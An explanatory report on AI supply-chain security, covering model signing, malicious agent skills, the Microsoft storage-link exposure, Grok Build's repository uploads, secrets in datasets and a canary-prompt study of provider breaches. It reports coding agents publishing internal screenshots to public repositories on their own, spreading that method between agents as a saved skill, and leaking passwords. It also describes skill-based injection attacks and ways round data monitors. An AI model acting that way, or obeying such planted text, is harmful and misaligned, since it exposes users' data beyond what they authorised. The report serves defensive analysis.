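Signing Privacy Filter would have helped only users who knew to expect OpenAI's signature. If the counterfeiter had copied OpenAI's signature file along with the model card, the signature check would have failed because of the added script and altered instructions. But if the counterfeiter had signed the altered files under another name, the check would have passed unless the user had specified OpenAI as the expected signer.

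Users also can't rely on the model's page to tell them which signer's identity to expect, because the counterfeiter writes the page for a counterfeit model. They need to get it from OpenAI's website or a list their employer maintains, and someone that careful would probably have noticed the wrong account name anyway. Signatures are more useful when software enforces them. A company can set its servers to load only models from approved signers, and then it matters less whether an employee reads the address. An employee could still run a downloaded script on a laptop, though.

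A signature would not have helped in the Amazon case. The attacker changed the code before the official pipeline built the release, so the pipeline would have signed the malicious version as usual. Customers who checked the signature would have trusted version 1.84.0 slightly more. AWS's bulletin includes that version's hash, which can help customers find the bad copy, but only because AWS already knew it was bad.

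Signing works best when an attacker gets into the system that stores the files but not the one that signs them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 2026) reported that intruders had used a malicious dataset to run code on the company's systems, and had taken credentials and some internal data. According to METR, which tests AI systems, the intruders were OpenAI's agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered public models, and its own published packages were clean. Users of a signed model could have checked for themselves that it was unaltered, because an intruder at Hugging Face wouldn't have the model maker's key.

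### Signed weights and the copies people run

People who run models on their own computers often download a quantised copy instead of the files the developer signed, because it needs less memory. These copies are usually made by somebody else. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the most downloaded repositories of such copies on Hugging Face and kept the 198 with usable files. None of the 198 included enough detail for an outsider to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same file. All of them lacked details of the build environment, meaning the compiler, the type of processor and the arithmetic settings. The file format, GGUF, has no field for these.

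The settings for arithmetic matter because computers round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and computes 1.23 × 1.11 − 1.36. The product is 1.3653. If the machine rounds this to 1.37 before subtracting, the answer is 0.01. If it rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.0053. A compiler setting controls when a program rounds, and in a quantised model the difference can change the values stored in the file. Two honest people can therefore convert the same model and get different hashes, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering.

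Whoever makes the copy can sign it, but the signature shows only who made it. A dishonest converter could also sign an altered copy.

Liu and Tsai also show that the problem is largely fixable. For four repositories that did disclose their inputs, the published details alone were not enough to reproduce any of the main 4-bit files. After working out two missing details, one of them the rounding setting, they reproduced seven of eight quantised files exactly on a common type of processor. A single compiler setting also made the results agree on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality. If converters used this setting and published the rest of their inputs, anyone could check that a copy was faithful to the original weights, though the check would not detect a malicious original.

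Publishers may also sign too few files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) demonstrates an attack through the templates and small programs used with a model, which people often change after the weights have been signed off. Signing the whole bundle and checking it when the model runs prevents this attack, but the paper reports that this practice is rare on open model hubs.

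### Why a signature cannot settle whether an instruction is safe

The problem is harder with instructions written for agents. A skill is a package of instructions, scripts and reference files that an agent loads when a task calls for it. Its main file, SKILL.md, is ordinary text. People share skills through marketplaces such as ClawHub, which serves the open-source agent OpenClaw. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that in early 2026 people could publish skills there without a formal review or a signature.

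Estimates of how many skills are malicious vary widely. Bhardwaj cites a count by Koi Security, which found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 then on ClawHub, or 12%. All but six came from a single campaign. *MalSkills* (2026) cites a scan of 98,380 skills from several platforms that confirmed only 157 as malicious, or 0.16%. Koi looked at one marketplace during an attack, which probably explains much of the gap. Another study found security weaknesses in 26.1% of 42,447 skills, but a weakness can be unintentional. Bhardwaj treats the 157 confirmed cases as support for the 26.1% rate, although the two studies counted different things.

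A signature on a skill doesn't show what will happen when an agent follows the text. The instruction to return a computer to a near-factory state was dangerous in a coding assistant on people's laptops, but a skill for resetting test machines could reasonably contain the same words and so have the same hash. Whether the instruction is safe depends on the machine, the agent's permissions and what the user wanted.

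A malicious sentence in a skill's description can influence an agent even if the agent never runs the skill's code, because the model receives the skill's text in the same sequence as the operator's instructions.

Ordinary security scanners are poorly suited to this because they look for known harmful code and don't process instruction documents, as *SkillGate* (2026) points out. Checking the code and the text separately isn't enough either, because the harm can come from the two together, as *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) finds. For example, a Heron skill might include a script that uploads error reports to a support server, and instructions that tell the agent to attach the project's settings to each report. The script is harmless and the instruction sounds helpful, but if the settings contain a password, the skill sends it to the server.

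A language model can read the text and the code together. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe, Chung and Tiwari, 2026) tested this with 35 malicious skills and 10 harmless ones. Checks of signatures, hashes, version numbers and known dangerous commands let through 52.9% of the malicious skills. When a model also compared each skill's description, permissions and instructions, the share fell to 7.9%, but the model rejected two of the ten harmless skills. The test was small, and neither percentage matches a whole number of skills out of 35, so the figures are only a rough guide.

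False alarms could be a serious obstacle on a large marketplace. If a checker wrongly rejected just 1% of harmless skills, a scan of 98,380 skills would produce about 980 false alarms along with the 157 malicious skills. Checkers can also miss attacks. Cisco warns users of its skill scanner that "no findings does not mean no risk", as Bhardwaj notes.

### Changes after approval

A skill can change after it passes an honest review. A publisher might get a harmless version approved and then replace it, especially if the marketplace stores only a link to the files, or somebody might alter the copy on a user's computer. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called SIGIL to prevent this. At least five reviewers examine each skill, and a registry that nobody can secretly edit stores the approved version or its hash. A loader that the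 agent can't bypass then makes sure the skill's text matches the approved version before the model receives it.

In tests, the loader caught every altered local copy, and checking on the user's side took less than half a millisecond. The reviewers' verdicts were 97.6% accurate. The loader probably did better because it only had to compare two hashes, while the reviewers had to judge what a text would lead an agent to do.

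SIGIL also fines reviewers who vote against the majority. This discourages careless votes, but it could discourage a reviewer who is the only one to notice a problem. If later evidence proves that reviewer right, SIGIL pays them a share of the other reviewers' fines, though Shen and colleagues concede that this may not cover the loss.

The approved hash doesn't cover anything that a skill fetches later. A skill might have the agent follow instructions on a web page, which the page's owner can change after the review. Reviewers of the counterfeit Privacy Filter would have faced the same problem, because its script fetched its command from outside.

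Harmless updates also need a new review, which can become tiresome. Badhe and colleagues tested an automatic check on 100 malicious and 100 harmless updates. At its strictest setting, it caught all the malicious updates but also flagged 37 harmless ones. A looser setting flagged only five harmless updates and still caught all the malicious ones, although attackers who knew the threshold might get some past it.

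Skills that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. Suppose one Heron skill reads customers' files and another sends email. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) describes how an attacker who controls something the agent reads during a task may get it to read the files and email them out. Both skills still match their signatures. SIGIL's loader lets the agent use, without asking, only the permissions that all the loaded skills share. These two share none, so the agent would have to ask before reading a file or sending an email. In Shen and colleagues' tests, SIGIL countered about 90% of attacks that combined skills. However, users have to answer more permission requests and may start to approve them without reading.

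Badhe and colleagues tracked the data instead. Their monitor marked everything that came from a protected file, blocked attempts to send it out, and required human approval for deletions. It stopped 200 of 250 simulated attacks. In the other 50, the model had paraphrased the secret, and the monitor missed it because it checked only for the exact text. A stricter monitor could block every outgoing message after the agent has read a protected file, but then a customer couldn't ask Heron to summarise a confidential design document and email the summary to a colleague.

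## Microsoft's storage link and coding agents: data exposed during development

The Amazon attacker had to trick a build machine into releasing a token, but developers also expose sensitive data without any attack, by publishing a link, password or picture that reveals more than they realise. In 2023, it emerged that Microsoft researchers had exposed 38 terabytes of internal files while sharing open models. By 2026, coding agents were making this kind of mistake while working for developers.

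### A download link with too much access

Microsoft's AI researchers had a public GitHub repository, robust-models-transfer, with code and models for image recognition. It included a link for downloading the models from Azure Storage, Microsoft's cloud storage service. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that the link also gave access to everything else in that storage account.

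The account was private, and an administrator looking at its settings would have seen nothing wrong. Azure lets anyone who has an account's secret key create a link that carries its own permissions, called a shared access signature or SAS. The permissions are written in the link, and a signature computed with the key prevents people from altering them. If Heron's makers wanted to share one model for a week, their link might end like this:

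```text
sr=b&sp=r&se=2026-12-12&sig=Zk3fQ...
```

Here `sr=b` limits the link to a single file, `sp=r` allows people to read it but not change it, `se` is the expiry date and `sig` is the signature. Microsoft's researchers got the scope, permissions and expiry date wrong. Their link covered the whole storage account, although readers needed only the models. It gave full control, so anyone could overwrite or delete files, and it was valid until October 2051.

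The link posted on GitHub in July 2020 was originally due to expire on October 5, 2021. On October 6, somebody extended it by thirty years, presumably because the download had just stopped working.

The private files included backups of two employees' computers, in which Wiz found passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees. Microsoft (2023) said that the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the exposed passwords, unless they no longer worked. Neither company reports that anyone misused the link, but misuse would be difficult to rule out because Azure logs the use of such links only if the customer has turned logging on for that account.

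The link also put the model weights at risk. According to Wiz, the models were in a format based on pickle, which can run code as it loads. An attacker could have used the link to replace a model with an infected one, and everyone who then followed Microsoft's instructions would have run the attacker's code. Users could have spotted the counterfeit Privacy Filter by its account name, but the infected model would have come from Microsoft's own storage. Overly permissive SAS links also put ordinary software at risk. Trend Micro's *ZDI-23-1527 and ZDI-23-1528* describes two ways attackers could have used them to replace releases of PC Manager, a Microsoft program for Windows.

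### Screenshots in public repositories

When a developer changes how a program looks, reviewers usually want before-and-after pictures. Until September 2026, GitHub's official image upload for pull requests worked only in a web browser, while coding agents work from the command line. *PixelLeak*, a study published that month by the security company Glow, found that many agents got around this by putting the pictures in a public repository, where anyone could download them.

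Glow found more than 13,000 internal images in over 900 repositories. The images came from developers at more than 300 organisations. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) puts the number of organisations at 343. Glow doesn't name the organisations but says they include a leading AI lab and one of the world's largest technology companies. At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to check a fix to a billing screen. The agent created a public repository in the developer's personal GitHub account and posted screenshots showing a utility company's billing records. The screenshots were still online when Glow contacted the manufacturer.

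In 93% of the cases, the images were in a repository an employee had created under their own username. That helps explain why security teams missed them, since a company normally monitors its own GitHub organisation and not employees' personal accounts.

To see how an agent reaches this decision, Glow gave Claude Code, running Opus 5, a private repository containing a version of Minesweeper. It asked the agent to change the header colour and show the result. The agent worked out that GitHub couldn't display pictures from a private repository in a pull request, and that adding image files would clutter the project. It therefore "created a new public repo" for them. In the reasoning that Glow quotes, the agent considers whether the reviewers will see the pictures, but not whether anyone else will.

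The agent called this the only way to meet both requirements, but by late June *gh-image* (2026), a free add-on, offered a better one. It uploads pictures from the command line and keeps those from private repositories private. Many agents instead found gitshot, a worse tool that publishes screenshots openly. About a third of the affected organisations had developers using it. Glow says agents found gitshot by themselves at several large organisations. Elsewhere the developers may have chosen it, so agents probably weren't responsible for all 13,000 images.

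The workaround also spread between agents. At one software vendor, agents began publishing screenshots in early July, and within a week more than a dozen had saved the method as a skill to use on every task. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, with summaries of features that were weeks or months from release.

The developers in Glow's examples had asked for proof that a change worked, not for anything to be made public. But the agent could use their GitHub login, which allowed it to create public repositories, so in practice they had given it much more permission than the task needed.

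On September 1, GitHub (2026) added a command-line option for attaching images and videos to pull requests, and said that coding agents could use it too. Most users no longer need the workaround, though the first version doesn't support GitHub Enterprise Server, which companies run on their own machines. The new option doesn't remove pictures that are already public, and an agent with the old method saved as a skill may keep using it until somebody edits the skill.

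An agent that can't find a file it needs can also read more than it should. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It instead read all of the computer's environment variables (settings that programs receive from the operating system, often including passwords) and leaked live passwords.

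### What Grok Build sent to xAI

In July 2026 a researcher found that xAI's coding agent, Grok Build, was uploading users' entire repositories. The program around the model did this automatically, without any decision by the model, unlike in PixelLeak, where a model made a bad decision.

cereblab (2026), in *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, routed the traffic of version 0.2.93 through a program that could decrypt and record it. The test repositories contained canary tokens, fake secrets each placed in one spot, so that a copy in the traffic showed which file had left the machine.

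Like any coding agent, Grok Build had to send some code to its model, but it didn't remove secrets first. When it read a .env file containing a fake password and a fake key, it sent both to xAI unchanged. It also included them in a session archive that it uploaded to storage.

The larger problem was a separate upload of the whole repository. cereblab told the agent to reply "OK" and not to open any files. Grok Build still uploaded the repository as a Git bundle, a single file from which Git can rebuild a project. cereblab rebuilt the project from the bundle and found its full history, along with the canary token from a file the agent had been told not to open. The test gave the same result on a second, unrelated repository.

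In another test, which used a 12 GB repository of random files that the agent never read, requests to the model totalled about 0.2 MB. Uploads to storage had reached 5.48 GB, roughly 27,800 times as much, when cereblab stopped recording. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex sent no such bundle in cereblab's comparison, according to The Hacker News (2026). Google's Gemini sent none while idle but ran out of quota before finishing a realistic task.

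Grok Build may have uploaded much more than one project for some users. A commenter on cereblab's analysis found 339 queued uploads in the program's log, in one session for the user's entire home folder. The log shows that Grok Build prepared to upload the folder, but doesn't show whether it finished. *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) quotes another user who reported watching it upload SSH keys, a password manager's database, documents, photos and videos.

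Most users had not knowingly agreed to this. The upload was on by default, and cereblab found no mention of it in the installation script or the quick-start guide. The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud* reports that xAI had marketed the tool as not transmitting code. Turning off "Improve the model" did not stop the upload, because that setting only controlled whether xAI could train on the data. cereblab found no evidence that xAI had trained on anyone's code.

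The uploads stopped on July 13, a day after the analysis appeared. cereblab ran the same version six more times and saw none. xAI had changed a setting on its server, which required no update from users, and it could have turned the uploads back on the same way. Elon Musk promised the company would delete everything users had uploaded. Willison found remnants of the upload feature, which appeared to be disabled, in the code xAI published soon afterwards.

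xAI also said that it had respected users' choice when they disabled data upload. That may be true, since the commenter found a line for the configuration file that did block the repository upload. But few people would have gone looking for a way to turn off a feature they didn't know about.

xAI also said it had never stored code from business customers with zero data retention, a setting or contract term that bars a provider from storing prompts or answers. It pointed other users to a privacy command, which cereblab tested and found to control storage, not transmission. With either protection, the code still leaves the machine, and the customer has to trust the provider to discard it.

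xAI has not explained why it collected whole repositories. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) adds that it was unclear how many users this affected, whether anyone had looked at the data and how customers could check that it was gone. Deleting the copies also doesn't make the passwords in them safe again, so users still had to replace those.

### Counting leaked secrets

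GitHub counted 39 million leaks of secrets in 2024, where a secret is a password, key or token that gives access. The figure indicates the size of the problem but provides little information about AI companies or how many of the secrets still worked.

In November 2025, Wiz's *Exposure Report* examined the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI firms, except for a few that had no presence on GitHub. It found at least one verified secret for 65% of them. Wiz searched more thoroughly than an ordinary scanner does, checking old versions of files, deleted forks, automated build logs and the personal accounts of people who seemed to work for these companies. One company with no public repositories still had a leak among the accounts of its 14 members.

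A single forgotten key puts a company in the 65%, so the figure doesn't measure how many were in serious danger, but some were. A Hugging Face token that Wiz found in a deleted fork gave access to about 1,000 of one company's private models. Earlier that year, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) had reported that a technical employee at xAI exposed a key on GitHub that worked for several unreleased Grok models. Anyone who found the key could have used those models but, unlike the people who downloaded LLaMA, would not have had the weights.

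In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey reports on a 2026 scan by Truffle Security, which makes the secret scanner TruffleHog. The company scanned about 815,000 public datasets, some 670,000 of them without errors, and found 221,303 different secrets that still worked when it tested them. The secrets were in 6,003 datasets, less than 1% of the total, but these included large collections of code and web pages that developers use to train open models.

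Most of the secrets got into the datasets through copying. Somebody leaks a key on GitHub or a web page, a program collects that page for a dataset, and other people build new datasets from the first one. Ayrey found 44% of the secrets in more than one dataset. One key, which a user had pasted into a ChatGPT conversation, ended up in 1,131 datasets because researchers published the conversation in a collection of chat logs.

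Many of the secrets probably protect nothing important. They include thousands of database passwords, for example, but the database names often suggest tutorials, and the median MongoDB database held only 2.8 MB. The 349 working GitHub tokens are a tiny share of the total and much more worrying. Of these, 223 could change code, 130 could change the automated steps that build and release it, and 110 could publish packages. (Some tokens could do several of these things, so the numbers add up to more than 349.)

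### From a leaked token to a changed release

With a token like that, somebody who finds a leak can tamper with a product. For Heron, it might happen like this:

1. An engineer asks a chatbot to fix a script and pastes in the whole file, including a GitHub token.
2. The chatbot's operator publishes conversations for research, and other people copy them into their own datasets.
3. An attacker scans one of these datasets, finds the token and asks GitHub what it is allowed to do.
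4. The attacker uses it to add a sentence to Heron's system prompt, or a command to the script that packages the product.
5. Heron's pipeline builds, signs and publishes the next version as usual, and customers install it.

The last two steps resemble the Amazon Q attack, except that here the attacker doesn't have to break into a build machine. If Heron's repository accepts changes only after a second person has approved them, the attacker cannot get past step 4. But an attacker with an administrator's token may be able to switch that rule off.

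An attacker with a token that can publish packages can skip step 4 and upload a finished package directly, and the source code that Heron's developers review will look normal. The 110 tokens probably work for GitHub's own package registry and not for the better-known ones, since Truffle Security found no working tokens for npm or PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. It also found 318 tokens that could upload software to Docker Hub, a registry of ready-to-run programs, and 237 Hugging Face tokens with write access. An attacker could use one of the Hugging Face tokens to replace a model's weights.

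### Finding secrets and making them expire

A secret scanner searches text for strings that look like a known kind of key. Some scanners then test the key with the provider, which removes most false alarms. Scanning takes little effort, and Ayrey reasonably recommends doing it both before publishing a dataset and before training on one. But scanners can miss keys from new AI services because they don't yet include the patterns for those keys.

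A scanner only helps if somebody acts on its alerts. Microsoft's scanner had detected the storage link, but the company wrongly marked the finding as a false positive. The mistake was easy to make because the researchers had published the link on purpose and only its settings were wrong. Microsoft has since extended its checks to flag SAS links that last too long or permit too much. Hugging Face emails people when its scans find a working secret, and Ayrey blames ignored emails for many of the keys that still worked.

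If a credential expires quickly, it matters less whether anyone reads the alert. If Microsoft's researchers had kept the original expiry date, the link would have stopped working more than 20 months before Wiz reported it. A token that lasts an hour is almost certain to be useless by the time a dataset containing it appears. But attackers who are already inside a system can still use a token within the hour, for example with a program that reads a build machine's memory.

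Microsoft recommends that SAS links last an hour or less. That suits a program that can request a new link whenever it needs one, but not a download page, where the link would keep expiring until someone extended it. For open models, Wiz's advice to keep externally shared files in a separate storage account is more practical. A misconfigured link would then expose only files that were already public, although the link should still be read-only.

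### Revoking credentials

Revocation means cancelling a credential before it expires. When GitHub finds a PyPI token in public, it tells PyPI, which revokes the token and emails the owner. PyPI (2023) counted 5,870 reports in about a year, many of them repeats, and 537 tokens that were still valid. Automatic revocation is probably one reason Truffle Security found no working PyPI tokens in 7.6 petabytes of data. Hugging Face does the same with its own tokens, but only for organisations on its Enterprise plan, and Truffle Security found 787 working Hugging Face tokens.

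The kind of link Microsoft used was harder to revoke. The researcher's browser signs the link, so Azure has no list of the links in circulation. The owner can't cancel just one and has to replace the account's key, which disables every other link signed with it. Microsoft did this within two days of Wiz's report but didn't put a new link on GitHub until July 7, almost two weeks later.

Outsiders who find a secret often can't get it revoked. In Wiz's study of AI companies, almost half of the warnings either never reached the company or got no reply. Truffle Security couldn't realistically email the owners of 221,303 secrets, and asked providers to let researchers report them in bulk.

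Revoking a key also does not retrieve data that somebody has already copied with it. Users of Grok Build could cancel the passwords in their repositories, but they could not take back the source code.

### Limiting what an agent can read and publish

Telling an agent not to read something is a weak control. In cereblab's test, the model may well have obeyed the instruction not to open any files, but the program uploaded them anyway. Even a firewall that let Grok Build contact only xAI would not have stopped the uploads, because the recorded ones went to the same server as the requests to the model. Limiting outgoing data would have worked better, since no ordinary coding request needs gigabytes.

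A more reliable method is to keep the files away from the agent. Heron's developers could run any coding agent on a virtual machine that contains only the project. They could also give it a copy without the version history, so that it can't upload a password somebody deleted last year. The agent would still send whatever remained in the project, so the current version should not contain passwords either.

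For the PixelLeak screenshots, the most useful limit is on what the agent can publish. An agent with a token for one private repository and no access to the developer's own login can't create a public repository in the developer's account. It might still try to upload the screenshots to an outside image host, so the virtual machine should also block sites that the task doesn't need. If a developer has to use a broader login, the agent's software can ask for approval before making anything public. Requests to create a public repository should be rare enough that the developer notices them.

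Most agents can be configured not to work unattended, so Glow advises companies to let their security team manage these settings (Markovic, 2026, *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*). That seems sensible, especially as an individual developer may turn off the approval requests to save time.

Scanning, expiry and revocation would not have kept the screenshots private. Glow points out that secret scanners read text, not images. A scanner that could recognise text in images might detect a password on the screen, but a customer's bill or an unreleased feature doesn't look like a key. Anyone can also view a picture in a public repository without a credential, so there is nothing to expire or revoke.

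## Two million marked prompts: where data sent to AI providers went

Even a carefully restricted coding agent has to send its prompts to a company that runs the model, and customers can't see what happens to them there. To find out, HD Moore, the chief research officer of the industrial security company Dragos, and Moore's team sent about two million prompts containing fake secrets to widely used AI services from July to November 2026, then watched for anyone using the secrets. Moore reported on November 19 in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026) that attackers had broken into three providers and that some requests for zero data retention had made no difference.

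### One secret per request

The secrets were canary tokens, like the ones cereblab planted to test Grok Build. Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, lists AWS keys, passwords for remote computers, unique links and references to private code repositories. The AWS keys worked, but they opened empty accounts that would record every action a thief took.

Dragos put a different long, random key in each prompt and sent each prompt to one provider. Nobody could guess such a key, so a login with it meant that somebody had read that prompt. Dragos could then look up which model, router and privacy setting the prompt had used, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*.

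When a prompt passes through several companies, a single used key doesn't show which of them leaked it. Suppose Heron's makers send four requests, each with its own key, and strangers use two of the keys:

| Key | Route | Did a stranger use it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Directly to provider A | Yes |
| 2 | Through a router to provider A | Yes |
| 3 | Through the same router to provider B | No |
| 4 | Directly to provider B | No |

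Key 2 could have leaked at the router or at provider A. Key 1 never passed through the router, so provider A almost certainly has a leak. Nobody used key 3, which suggests that the router isn't leaking. An unused canary token doesn't prove that nobody read the prompt, though, because a thief can copy a key and never try it.

An opened link is weaker evidence than a used key. People don't log in to a stranger's cloud account by accident, but software opens links for many ordinary reasons, such as checking for malware or showing a preview.

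### How Dragos traced the routes

Encryption protects a prompt as it travels between companies, but each router decrypts it to decide where to send it, as Faisal notes. Every company on the route can therefore read the prompt, including ones the customer has never heard of.

Dragos used two tricks to find them, which KBY Technologies describes. Moore compares the method to traceroute, a standard tool that lists the machines between two computers. Many AI services accept a link to a picture in place of the picture itself, so some machine along the route has to download it. Dragos included a link to its own server in each request and recorded the address of every machine that fetched the picture. The team also sent slightly faulty requests. A router that receives an error message from the next company passes it on inside a message of its own, so the customer might get something like this:

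```text
Router error: provider answered "Gateway error:
upstream answered 'Engine error: temperature must be a number'"
```

The customer knew about the router and expected an engine to run the model, but the message reveals a gateway between them.

Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred of them included a system it couldn't identify. Many may be harmless, such as servers a provider rents under another company's name, but a customer can't ask an unknown company what it stores. One seller also secretly added about 1,000 tokens (the word pieces a model reads) to every prompt, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026).

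### Thieves at three hosting providers

Attackers were stealing prompts from three companies that host models. The earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the companies knew until Moore's team told them in November.

The largest theft happened in a few short periods in late October. Dragos sent one provider a couple of hundred AWS keys in those periods, each in its own request, and the attacker got all of them. The provider was also handling real customers' requests then, so the attacker almost certainly copied those too (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

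The attacker tried some of the keys within hours. Inside an account, they looked for stored files and more passwords, and tried to switch on AWS's hosted AI models and create new users, which would have preserved their access after the owner cancelled the key. AWS received tens of thousands of commands made with the bait keys. Faisal describes one bait key that Dragos sent on October 21. Somebody first used it the next day and was still using it three weeks later, although the account was empty.

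One attacker seems to have been inside two of the providers at once, because a single rented server used secrets from both.

### Why zero retention did not protect the prompts

In the two smaller breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a zero-retention mark. "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," Moore wrote. To see why, it helps to follow a request through a simplified provider:

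1. A server at the entrance receives the request and decrypts it.
2. The server checks the customer's account and the request's format, and rejects faulty requests.
3. The model computes an answer.
4. The provider's software decides what to store, and skips requests marked for zero retention.

The mark only has an effect at step 4. An intruder who copies requests at step 1 has the prompt by then, and has no reason to make their program check for the mark.

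Dragos believes that the keys stolen in October were taken as requests reached the provider, because some came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. KBY Technologies notes that this is Dragos's interpretation of the pattern, not a confirmed cause. An intruder could also have obtained the same keys from a log of incoming requests, if the provider kept one that included rejected requests. The difference matters to customers because a log containing marked prompts would break the provider's promise not to store them, while theft on arrival could happen even if the provider kept that promise.

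The clue about rejected requests also comes only from the largest breach. The marked requests that Dragos reports stolen were taken from the other two providers, so thieves may have copied them as they arrived or found copies that the providers should not have kept.

Together AI, an inference provider, has said that stored samples of its customers' prompts were stolen. It had kept the samples, mostly from four days in June and July, in a private Hugging Face repository for software testing. Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that an AI coding agent then put a credential for that repository into the company's public code. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* adds that an outsider downloaded the samples, which included five of the researchers' decoy credentials, and tested secrets found in them.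 The last of the four days was July 14, which fits the timing of the earliest breach in Dragos's study, but Dragos hasn't said whether Together AI is one of the study's three providers.

### Sellers who logged what passed through them

Dragos also found prompts leaking through an online marketplace where people resell access to models. The marketplace sends each request to the seller with the lowest price. A seller can therefore collect other people's prompts without breaking into any system, by offering the lowest price and turning on request logging.

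The sellers Dragos traced looked like individuals on home internet connections. They were probably passing requests on to a real provider and keeping a copy, rather than running large models at home. One person, using a Mac on home broadband in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them. The same Mac was then used to test several of the planted AWS keys.

Dragos had sent one of those keys through a different router, which was quietly forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace. That router's customers had no way of knowing that strangers could read their prompts. The operator has since told Dragos that it stopped the forwarding. Dragos doesn't name the marketplace or the router.

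### An AI lab that opened private links

The most frequent leak in the study involved a Chinese AI lab. Between July and October, the lab's systems opened the secret links from more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models. They did so for about two-thirds of the prompts labelled "no data collection" or zero data retention, so the labels gave no visible protection.

Choosing an American host did not reliably keep data away from the lab either. Some US companies resell the lab's models, and prompts sent to them triggered the same link-opening program. A customer's host might therefore pass requests on to the lab the customer was trying to avoid.

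Dragos's study doesn't name the lab. A week later, The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Dragos had identified MiniMax as the company that exposed users' data. MiniMax had already published an explanation dated November 24, which *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarises. The company said its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. It acknowledged that some of these requests had carried a zero-retention mark. MiniMax said it had turned the system off on the forwarding routes it had confirmed and deleted the links from its logs. It also said it had found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached outsiders.

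By this account, MiniMax kept parts of prompts that it was not supposed to keep. For some customers, a link must itself be kept secret because it gives access to private files. For example, anyone who had Microsoft's misconfigured storage link could read the files behind it, and a program that opens a private link may download the document itself.

It is less clear whether security monitoring explains everything. The South Korean journalist 송 (2026) reports in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* that test links sent to MiniMax's models were opened 40 to 130 hours after the requests. A check that late can't stop a dangerous request, though it might help a company investigate abuse. The Hacker News reports that a program on another cloud service tried to copy private code repositories mentioned in the prompts, and that this happened only with the unnamed lab's models. Copying a repository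 goes further than an ordinary link check.

Another piece of evidence does not prove that a full prompt was stored. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, somebody posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, and concluded from this that the person who posted it was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. But that person could have found the link in a security log that contained nothing else from the prompt, like the one MiniMax describes. The six devices could also have belonged to employees investigating Dragos's complaint.

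### How OpenRouter responded

On November 22, the router OpenRouter removed three providers and notified all customers who might have been affected, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It also ended zero-retention eligibility for 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's access point for one model. The company said the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

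OpenRouter removed some of the 125 endpoints only as a precaution, so the number doesn't show how many had leaked or stored data. The company hasn't named the providers it removed, and they may not be the three that attackers broke into.

OpenRouter's *Providers* page gives companies labels such as "No training" and "ZDR" (zero data retention). Customers had little way to check these labels. OpenRouter is now adapting Dragos's method to test providers continually, and is examining network routes for hidden forwarding. An endpoint that lost its eligibility must pass validation to regain it.

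The programmer Rašić (2026) calls the zero-retention setting "sort of a wish, not a hard rule" in *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*. Rašić adds that there was no security breach, only providers who broke their promises. That description fits the marketplace sellers and the AI lab, but not the three hosting providers, which were victims themselves.

OpenRouter links to notices from the providers Novita, Phala and Together AI. Novita's notice is about MiniMax requests, which supports Dragos's finding about resold models. Atlas Cloud, another reseller, told customers who had used three of MiniMax's models on its platform to treat any secret in their requests to those models as exposed.

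### How far the results reach

Dragos sells security products and services, including some for the software supply chain, so it gains when companies worry about their suppliers. It also hasn't named the breached providers, which makes most of its claims hard to check. However, other companies have confirmed parts of the study despite good reason to deny them. MiniMax admitted opening links from marked requests, and Together AI acknowledged that the stolen samples included the decoys. The evidence for the marketplace finding still comes mainly from Dragos.

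The secrecy also leaves some customers uninformed. OpenRouter notified its own users, but people who sent prompts to the breached providers some other way have to rely on those providers to tell them about the breach.

The study can't show how often prompts leak in general, because the researchers chose which services, models and routes to test. A couple of hundred stolen keys out of two million prompts is about 0.01%, yet at one provider the attacker took 100% of the requests Dragos sent during parts of October. Customers of other providers can't estimate their own risk of a leak from either figure. The counts are minimums, since Dragos could detect a theft only if somebody used what they had stolen.

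### Ways to limit the exposure

The simplest way to shorten a route is to buy directly from the company that runs the model. This cuts out the router and any resellers, each of which could leak data. In October, for example, an AI aggregator exposed more than 18 million files, including chat records, by leaving a database open on the internet, according to *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

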